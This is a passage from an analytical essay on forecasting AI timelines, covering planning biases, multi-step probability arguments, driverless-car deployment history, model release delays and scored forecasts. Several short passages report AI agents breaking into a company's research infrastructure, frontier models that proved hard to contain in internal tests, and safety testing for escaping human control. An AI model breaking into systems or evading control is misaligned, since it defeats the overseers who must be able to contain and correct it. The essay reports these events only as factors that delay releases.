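| | putting on the chosen clothes (at the end) | 49 minutes |

Naming a quick part made people expect the whole task to be quicker. Naming a small part at the very end of the preparations produced shorter estimates than naming one at the very beginning, apparently because it led people to imagine the rest in less detail. Naming parts that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, didn't change the estimates significantly.

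These results do not fit well with support theory, which holds that more detail adds support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues instead propose that people narrow their attention to the listed items. They cite an earlier finding that people judged "death due to pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than "death due to disease". The partial list of minor causes had made the whole category seem smaller.

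In experiments by Carney (2023), unpacking lengthened time estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance, like traffic on the way to work, and not when they saw it as a matter of missing knowledge. This result comes from a conference poster and deserves limited weight, but it may matter here because much of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from missing knowledge. A list of release steps is still useful as a checklist, but it is an unreliable way to correct a date because listing routine tasks might shorten the estimate.

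### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long list can also make an event seem far too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, the chance of surviving all six is 1.6%, which Silver rounded to about 2%. Trump won. One outcome can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but Yudkowsky argues that the method would have given almost any candidate a low chance.

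He identifies three mistakes in such arguments. People forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, and a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. People also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. And they leave out routes that skip a stage.

The second mistake grows quickly with the number of steps. If ten steps each have a true probability of 97%, the chance of all ten is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 90% gets 35%. A forecaster who gives every step 80% will put the event at 33% with five steps, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. The forecaster often chooses how many steps to list, and the probability of the event shouldn't depend on that choice.

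It is less clear whether people are too cautious about single steps, because in general they are overconfident. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were of the answer. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to 1 they were right 90% of the time. If someone that overconfident multiplied their probabilities for each step, the result would be too high. Caution is probably more common in people who list steps to argue that something won't happen, so the purpose of a list is a clue to whether its estimate is too high or too low.

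Engineers make the first of Yudkowsky's mistakes when they multiply failure rates as if the failures were independent. By that method, five emergency cooling systems that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together once in ten billion times. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five because their electrical cables ran close together. Shared causes make both total failure and total success more likely than the multiplied probabilities.

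### Ten steps to transformative AI

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published an essay arguing that transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 is less than 1% likely. They defined this as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
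| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
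| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them is valid, and it would be unfair to dismiss the essay just for having ten steps. The result depends on whether each estimate really assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 46% for chips and power is supposed to describe a world that already has the algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and robots. Investors in that world would have an enormous incentive to build factories and power plants. Even without such a system, the largest AI sites have already grown quickly despite shortages of power and equipment.

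The same figures give a much higher probability if they are really unconditional guesses about conditions with shared causes. If the five technical conditions are so closely linked that the others hold whenever the least likely one does, their joint probability is 16%, not 1.1%. Multiplying by the probabilities of the last five conditions gives 6%, fifteen times the published figure. On this reading, the true value would lie somewhere between the published figure and 6%.

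Some of the steps may not be necessary. Even if an AI learned no faster than a person, it could still spread through the economy quickly, because a company can train one copy and then duplicate it. Dropping the requirement that AI learn faster than people raises the total probability from 0.4% to 1%. Also dropping the requirement for robots, which limits the milestone to mental work, raises it to 1.7%.

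The last five conditions are the most doubtful. Together they give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment, so the forecast could not exceed 38% even if every technical condition were certain to be met. But wars and depressions usually delay a technology without ending it. If the technology were ready by 2033, a five-year interruption would still leave five years before the deadline. Derailment matters mainly if the technology would otherwise arrive just before the deadline, and 38% seems much too low if it would arrive earlier.

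By comparison, the LEAP panel's answers work out to roughly a 25% chance of AGI by 2042, for a milestone that leaves out physical work. That omission is not enough to explain the gap. Progress since 2023 also makes the essay's 60% for algorithms and 40% for fast learning look low, now that several forecasters expect AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. That progress has less bearing on the parts of the argument about robots and factories, which are still worth taking seriously. The 0.4% estimate is far too low, but a forecaster who lists the physical steps and gives them realistic probabilities will still get a later date for transformative AI than for AI that does mental work.

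A simple test for arguments like this is to estimate a group of steps both separately and together. A forecaster who multiplies five probabilities and gets 1% should also estimate directly how likely all five conditions are to hold. If that estimate is 10%, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the forecaster has to find out which before publishing either.

### How AI forecasters allow for what they left out

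In 2026 the AI Futures Project found that its forecasting model left out a step. When simulated research produced better algorithms, the simulated AI benefited from them at once, but a real company would first have to train a new model that used them. The team added the training run in its August update, and this made very fast "takeoffs" (the progress from an Automated Coder to much more powerful AI) less likely. It gave this as an example of something it had overlooked and warned that there might be others.

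The team also found an error in how it had calibrated the model. The team had assumed that AI was contributing nothing to present progress. AI's contribution was too small to matter at the time, but as it grew, the assumption made the model underestimate how much effective compute lay behind each recent gain in ability, and its dates came out too early. The error was an omitted effect rather than a missing step.

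Brendan Halstead adjusted the takeoff forecast because the model's omissions could make takeoff look too fast or too slow. Halstead imposed a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulated runs, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out. Halstead also gave each run a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip development and production.

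Halstead's adjustment to the Automated Coder date, which cut the model's 70% and nearly 90% to 60% and 80%, went only one way. AI Futures Project lists several reasons for caution, including unknown unknowns, but no calculation for the size of the cut. It is possible to work out what the cut implies. The new figures are what a forecaster would get by giving the model a 25% chance of being wrong, and assuming that if it is wrong, the chance of an Automated Coder is 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035:

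0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Other combinations give the same totals, so this may not be what Halstead believes, but it turns a vague feeling of overconfidence into assumptions that others can dispute. The 25% looks low, given how far the acceleration at Anthropic fell outside the model's predictions.

Lifland made a larger correction to the older model. He moved the date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, which lengthened the wait from April 2025 by 30% to 55%. That is more than the typical overrun on NASA's missions but less than the students' 64%. In August 2026 he made a smaller correction to the new model because the team had tested it more thoroughly. By November, though, his median for the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027. If that median is right, the old model's date for the coder was already too late, and his correction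 increased the error.

Three kinds of evidence could justify the size of a correction, but none gives a precise figure. The fault-tree results suggest that people should multiply their allowance for "everything else" by two or three, but the experimenters had removed about half the tree, and nobody knows how much is missing from a model of AI research. Records of past overruns apply to projects with a plan. The team's own mistakes are the most relevant evidence, but there are few of them and they are in both directions.

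The evidence that people's ranges are too narrow is stronger than the evidence that their estimates err in one direction. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside 20% to 50% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail, and all seven missed. A forecast of when an AI capability will arrive may omit both required steps and possible routes, so this evidence favours widening the distribution at both ends over moving all of it later. In a release plan, most of the missing items are probably required steps, so a later date makes more sense.

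Scores from one or two updates won't be enough to show how large the corrections should be, because an ordinary revision, such as Kokotajlo's in early 2026, can be about as large as Lifland's whole correction.

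## How long working systems took to reach the public

Getting from a working prototype to public use can take a long time, as it did for driverless cars. Executives announced dates for them throughout the 2010s, and one journalist explained in 2010 why he expected such dates to slip. The cars now carry paying passengers. Language models have reached the public far faster, but in 2026 companies began holding back their strongest models.

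### Promised dates for driverless cars

Engineers had cars that steered themselves decades before anyone could buy a ride in one. In the 1950s and 1960s, General Motors, RCA and others buried cables and magnets in test roads for cars to follow, and pilot projects in Nebraska and New Jersey worked. iCar's *בלי ידיים* (2026), a history from an Israeli motoring site, reports that these systems were due on the market by 1975 but that their backers gave up once they saw the cost of wiring cross-country highways. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Google began a self-driving project in 2009, and that project became the company Waymo in 2016.

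The forecasts of the 2010s were mostly for large numbers of cars within a few years:

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: complete autonomy in under two years, then at least a year for regulators | Not met by mid-2019 |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to Times Square untouched by the end of 2017 | Not met |
| December 2016 | Daimler, GM and Ford: driverless cars on the road within five years | Depends on whether test cars count |
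| May 2018 | Fiat Chrysler: Waymo will buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet | Waymo was still far from that scale in late 2026 |
| 2019 | Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Not met |

Musk's 2016 statements come from a list in an investors' forum thread, *Tesla Settles Another Fatality Case Out of Court*. The carmakers' promise is also second-hand. The World Economic Forum's *The car industry is heading towards a driverless future* (2017) quotes an interview in which Henrik Christensen, a robotics professor, described it. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that in 2018 he thought large-scale service was close and was excited by the minivan order. The million robotaxis drew more doubt. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat them if they appeared, and Brooks agreed to join him.

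Google and Waymo took 11 years to open the first public ride service with nobody in the driver's seat, which began around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020.

Six years later, Waymo's service is large for a taxi company but accounts for a tiny share of driving. It gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Spread over 62,000 minivans, that would be about eight rides per vehicle per week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's entire record is less than 0.01% of one year's driving.

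Waymo's cars have also lost access to some roads they had been allowed to use. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By November 30 it had also issued two safety recalls (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) and had no fix yet for one of the faults.

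### The Lee–Avent bet

In November 2010 the writer Ryan Avent argued on Twitter that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee disagreed, and they bet $500. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) gives the terms. Avent would win if, on the girl's 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three or four hours later. The car had to be generally available to buy or to hire as a taxi, which ruled out research prototypes and limited regulatory trials. Nobody could help guide it, either in the car or remotely.

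Lee gave four reasons for expecting to win. Cars of the time still needed a person to take over in tricky situations. Turning a prototype into a product that careless customers can use almost always takes longer than people expect, especially when a fault can kill someone. Manufacturers would face lawsuits after every crash, even if their cars were safer than human drivers. Regulators would be slow to approve the cars, because the public would blame them more for deaths caused by a new technology than for ordinary ones.

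The bet came due in March 2026 and Lee won. In the podcast he hosts with the policy analyst Dean Ball (Lee and Ball, *AI Summer*), he was judged to have been "right for the wrong reasons". He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and a long tail of unusual situations had done more to limit Waymo's growth. He had also guessed in 2010 that an authoritarian Asian state such as China or Singapore would be first, because its government could withstand a backlash, but Arizona was ahead of both.

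Lee also misjudged how the steps fit together. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problem, but not both, because politicians wouldn't start on the legal problem until the technical one was nearly solved. In practice the two overlapped. Florida already permitted autonomous vehicles by early 2017, more than three years before the Phoenix service opened. The freeway ban also shows that legal approval is not a one-time step.

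The terms would have been hard to meet even if Waymo had been much bigger. They required a route between two cities, which in practice means freeways, and they banned remote guidance. Waymo employs remote operators, some of them in the Philippines. Lee and Ball discussed a senator's questioning of a Waymo executive about them in February 2026. A judge would have had to decide whether those operators' work counted as remote guidance.

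### What the early dates left out

Each of these delayed or limited the service, and few of the dates in the table allowed for any of them:

- Rare events. Lee thought that driving on typical roads in normal conditions was "practically a solved problem" in 2010, and that handling failures was the hard part. Bad weather, erratic drivers and missing lane markings make up little of the mileage but much of the engineering.
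- Construction closures, which led to the loss of freeway access described by Fortune.
- Maps and connectivity. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* reports that Waymo depends on detailed maps and a data connection, and that some of its cars stopped and blocked junctions during a large power cut in San Francisco in late 2025. The article is a weak source, but the failure it describes is a typical omitted dependency.
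- Remote support, which means that a "driverless" service still has to hire and supervise staff.
- Regulation. Musk's June 2016 forecast is the exception in the table because it did include this step. It was still wrong, because the technical step took much longer than two years.
- Demand. *Self driving car bets*, a forum essay by someone who had bet on earlier deployment, lists the pandemic as a major setback for ride-hailing.

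That essay also disputes the usual lesson from this history. It argues that investors paid for a speculative technology that most experts and people in the industry thought unlikely to be ready by 2023. Christensen, for example, put driverless cars 10 to 15 years away, or between late 2026 and 2031, in the same interview in which he reported the carmakers' five-year promises. So the carmakers' dates, like the students' thesis dates, were mostly too early, and outsiders did better. The essay also argues that the outcome depended on so many accidents that any forecast over seven years should have had wide error bars.

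*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes one of the bigger bets, which is still open. The programmer John Carmack bet the blogger codinghorror $10,000 for charity that cars meeting "level 5" would be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030. Level 5 means that the car does all the driving in all conditions short of a natural disaster or an emergency. A service that avoids freeways doesn't qualify, so Carmack could lose even if driverless taxis are common by then.

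### From a trained language model to a release

A company that has finished training a language model still has several jobs to do before the public can use it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers most of them for one model:

1. Tests for dangerous abilities. Google assessed whether Argon could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control. Outside testers repeated some of this work.
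2. Safeguards. These include filters that run while the model is answering, and tests of how well they withstand users who try to trick the model. Google also monitors accounts after launch and can act against abusers.
3. Trusted access, in which selected organisations get the model first, sometimes with fewer restrictions.
4. Serving capacity. The company needs enough chips to answer everyone's questions while it also trains the next model, and data-centre delays make those chips scarcer.

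For Argon, the last stage, from announcement to general release, took 13 days. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu's second post announced its general availability on October 13. In between, the model went to members of Google's Fairwind programme for governments and trusted partners, and through a voluntary US government process for testing models before release. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google said that before general release it had to strengthen its protections against misuse and against malicious instructions hidden in the model's input, its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the isolated environments in which agents run. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google planned to start with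 paying software developers and subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. This probably also limited early demand for chips.

Some planned models are never released, so a forecast for a named model needs to include some probability of that. Google had intended to release Gemini 3.5 Pro earlier in 2026 but moved on to Gemini 4 instead, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Digital Trends also ran a headline about OpenAI cancelling a model that it couldn't trust to follow the rules.

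The steps between a working model and its public release changed during 2026. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that British and American government institutes could test models before release but that companies had no obligation to listen to them. On June 29, Lee's newsletter Understanding AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A forecaster who listed every step in April would have missed government approval, which was holding up a release by the end of June.

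Safety problems inside companies can also delay a model. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved Astra work to more secure systems. The computing power used for Astra experiments fell by a further 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the restrictions delayed Astra much more than the company's research as a whole.

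The known gaps are short compared with those for cars:

| Model | In existence by | Open to the public | What came between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos class | February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Access for security partners only, then new safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | late July 2026 | September 2026 | Training pause, tighter security |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026, or earlier | October 13, 2026 | Government and partner testing |

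The September release date comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The late-July date is programmer Simon Willison's guess (2026) about when OpenAI's staff had the model, though OpenAI has confirmed that it was running Astra experiments then. Google has not said when it finished training Argon, so the gap for Argon is a minimum.

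The release times in this section cover only models that came out. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether future models should stay inside the companies. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

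### Why release dates have become a poor sign of capability

A constant release delay shifts a trend without changing its slope. If every model comes out three months after the company finishes it, the line through the public models is three months late. A growing delay makes the slope too shallow. Suppose a company finishes an equally large improvement every three months, and the delay before release grows by a month each time. The public then gets an improvement every four months, and progress looks 25% slower than it is. If the delay grows by three months each time, progress looks half as fast. If the company stops releasing its best models, public progress stops while internal progress continues.

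The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is hard to see in the company's public models alone, as thezvi points out, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose.

The model a company releases can also differ from the one it announced. In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Deep Think system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google described the version it put in its app as a "variation" of that model. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI found that the public version gave a wrong answer to one grade-school word problem and cited papers that did not exist. The Decoder reports that the olympiad version had more thinking time, which uses more computing power on every question. OpenAI's gold medal, announced the same week, came from an internal model. In both cases,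 a forecaster who relied on public products would have dated olympiad-level mathematics too late.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

A released model may not be able to do the work its test scores suggest. METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks with clear answers, but office work, as Lee notes, depends on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

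In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared AI agents' performance on real research tasks with estimates from benchmark scores, using data that AI companies published in autumn 2026. Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's did so on tasks that would take about 16 minutes. The benchmark estimates were about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. OpenAI's 16 minutes includes an increase Naam made to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

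OpenAI's own numbers allow a check. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Suppose that the typical task in each group is 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric middle), and fit METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
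|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October 80% figure matches Naam's, although the exact agreement is partly luck, since each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. The time horizon on OpenAI's real work has roughly followed METR's trend at a 50% success rate but has hardly changed at 80%, because agents became much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. Naam's finding that real progress is much slower than the forecasts applies to the 80% level.

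Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These success rates are consistent with that announcement only because the intern works under human direction. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

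Google's conclusions about its own research are more modest. Headings in its safety report state that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that humans remain involved even where agents have automated some of the work.

The best reply to Naam is that METR never expected its task lengths to carry over directly to real work. Its human times come from people new to a project, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three to four times, which is about two doublings, or eight months at METR's pace. OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates by an AI classifier, not measured human times. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder and vaguer work, which lowers its success rate at any given task length. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned of an effect in the other direction, because part of the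 improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

More importantly, AI can speed up research without reaching an 80% success rate unaided. If an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, and the researcher does the task by hand when it fails, each attempt saves an average of 83 minutes (46% of three hours). The attempt is worthwhile whenever briefing the agent and checking its work take less time than that. This probably explains why 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. METR's interviews at Anthropic, which thezvi quotes, also suggest that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

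Naam's gap therefore matters most for milestones at which people stop checking the AI's work. The Automated Coder is one of these, since a company can't lay off its engineers if it still needs them to find the failures. Taken at face value, a gap of 33 to 41 times is a little over five doublings. That would take about 20 months at four months per doubling, and longer if the 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as it did in 2026. The gap matters much less for predicting when AI will double the pace of research that people supervise.

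### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades. They separate the invention of new methods from product development, adoption by individuals, and the slower *diffusion* in which organisations rearrange their work around the products. Only invention moves at the speed of AI research. They attribute the slow payoff from electricity to diffusion, since factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Diffusion is slower still where errors are dangerous, because users need evidence of reliability that only accumulates with use. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying a tool and relying on it. In one survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this amounted to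 between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Other software has spread slowly even when it was free. Brooks notes that every computer science graduate student knew of Linux within five years of its start in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. When Claude Mythos Preview set a record on METR's chart in May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argued that the record alone wouldn't persuade companies to hand over their work. Lee's podcast with Avent named data-centre construction and the slowness of large organisations as the main bottlenecks for language models.

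There is also strong evidence of fast adoption, but the rate depends on who is adopting. Messages to ChatGPT on advanced science and mathematics rose 47% during 2025, to nearly 8.4 million a week, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), a rate that doubles them about every 22 months. Anthropic says its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, doubling every three and a half months. Inside OpenAI, the agent time each researcher uses grew 11-fold between May and October 2026, doubling about every six weeks.

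Growth like this can still leave full adoption many years away. If AI use spreads along an S-shaped logistic curve, the odds of a given piece of work being done with AI, s/(1 − s) for a share s, grow by a constant factor each year. Starting from a 1% share of some kind of work:

| Odds double every | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 9.8 years |
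| 3 years | 20 years | 29 years |

Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades matches the bottom row of the table, and most AI companies' plans match the top row. Both could be right for different kinds of work. The economist Avi Goldfarb, who co-wrote a 2018 book on the economics of AI, admits in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines* that he did not foresee how quickly AI would learn to handle language and coding. The usual examples of disruption at the time were driving and radiology, and there are still plenty of radiologists. A wrong line of code usually takes a programmer a few minutes to fix, but a wrong turn by a car can kill someone. Lee drew the same distinction in 2010 between a dropped phone call and a crash.

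The argument that new technology spreads slowly also has little bearing on forecasts that depend on automating AI research, because only a handful of companies need to adopt the technology. They built it, they employ people who know how to check it, and their researchers already use it more heavily than almost anyone else. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks will delay AI's effects on the wider economy, but it can delay a Superhuman AI Researcher only by reducing the revenue that pays for the chips.

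## Forecasts scored against what happened

Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Resolved forecasts of AGI itself are still lacking, but enough shorter-range forecasts about test scores, company revenue and AI's use at work have now resolved to show how large the errors were and in which direction.

### How to score a date

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. For well-calibrated 80% intervals, that share should be about 80%. In his October 2026 review, Todd found that the outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals. If those were 80% intervals, he should have expected four. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of overconfidence. A forecaster can also score well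 on coverage by giving very wide ranges, since a range of 1 to 1,000 years for everything will nearly always be right.

Scoring the whole distribution avoids that. For each year, take 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't, subtract the probability the forecaster gave, and square the difference. The total is a yearly version of the *continuous ranked probability score*, and lower is better. Here are two invented forecasts for an event that happens in 2029:

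| By the end of | Happened? | Wide forecast | Squared error | Narrow forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 2028 | no | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 2029 | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2031 | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 0.45 | | 0.82 |

The narrow forecast missed by only about a year, but it scores worse because it was so sure of 2030. The rule is also *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p and states q, the expected squared error for that year is

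p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when q equals p.

Events that haven't happened yet are harder to score. At the end of 2028, a reviewer could fill in the first two rows of the table and leave the rest blank, which is fair to both forecasters. But it is a mistake to score only the events that have already happened. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a median wait of five years. After five years, about 50 will have happened, all before their median dates. A reviewer who looked only at those 50 would conclude that the forecaster's dates were always too late.

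Reviewers sometimes compare an old forecast with newer ones instead of waiting for the outcome. Astral Codex Ten calls the 2050s date in Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report about twenty years too late, though human-level AI has not arrived. That judgment may well be right, but for now the comparison only measures how much opinion has changed.

### The record before 2025

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to*. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another as much as non-experts did, and their predictions were much like those that had already failed.

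A later analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered cash prizes and used questions with definite answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a larger tournament, answering 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 that have come due. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to do:

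| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four rows are independent evidence. If they were, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But better language models were behind all four results, and if the rows count as a single surprise, the odds are nearer 3 to 1. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

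Individuals in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that simply continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. The institute adds that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a formula.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that runs forecasting surveys, began asking readers for predictions about 2025. The 421 people who answered were far from typical. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results:

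| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
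| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Of the 906 intervals, 702 (77%) contained the result, close to the 80% target. The figure was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for the two questions about the wider world. The intervals covered only seven outcomes, so they should not be treated as 906 separate tests. One surprise in revenue made dozens of people wrong at once.

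Even the accurate medians were partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, and the top FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The 40% in the table combines the earlier underestimate with forecasters' overreaction to the announcement.

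Cotra came third in the survey. Scoring her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 forecasts have been much less accurate, and nearly all the errors are in the same direction. The first four rows below come mainly from Todd, and the time-horizon row also uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute.

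| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solution to a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel: 3.4 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

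Todd had expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so the result came more than three years early. He had been more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

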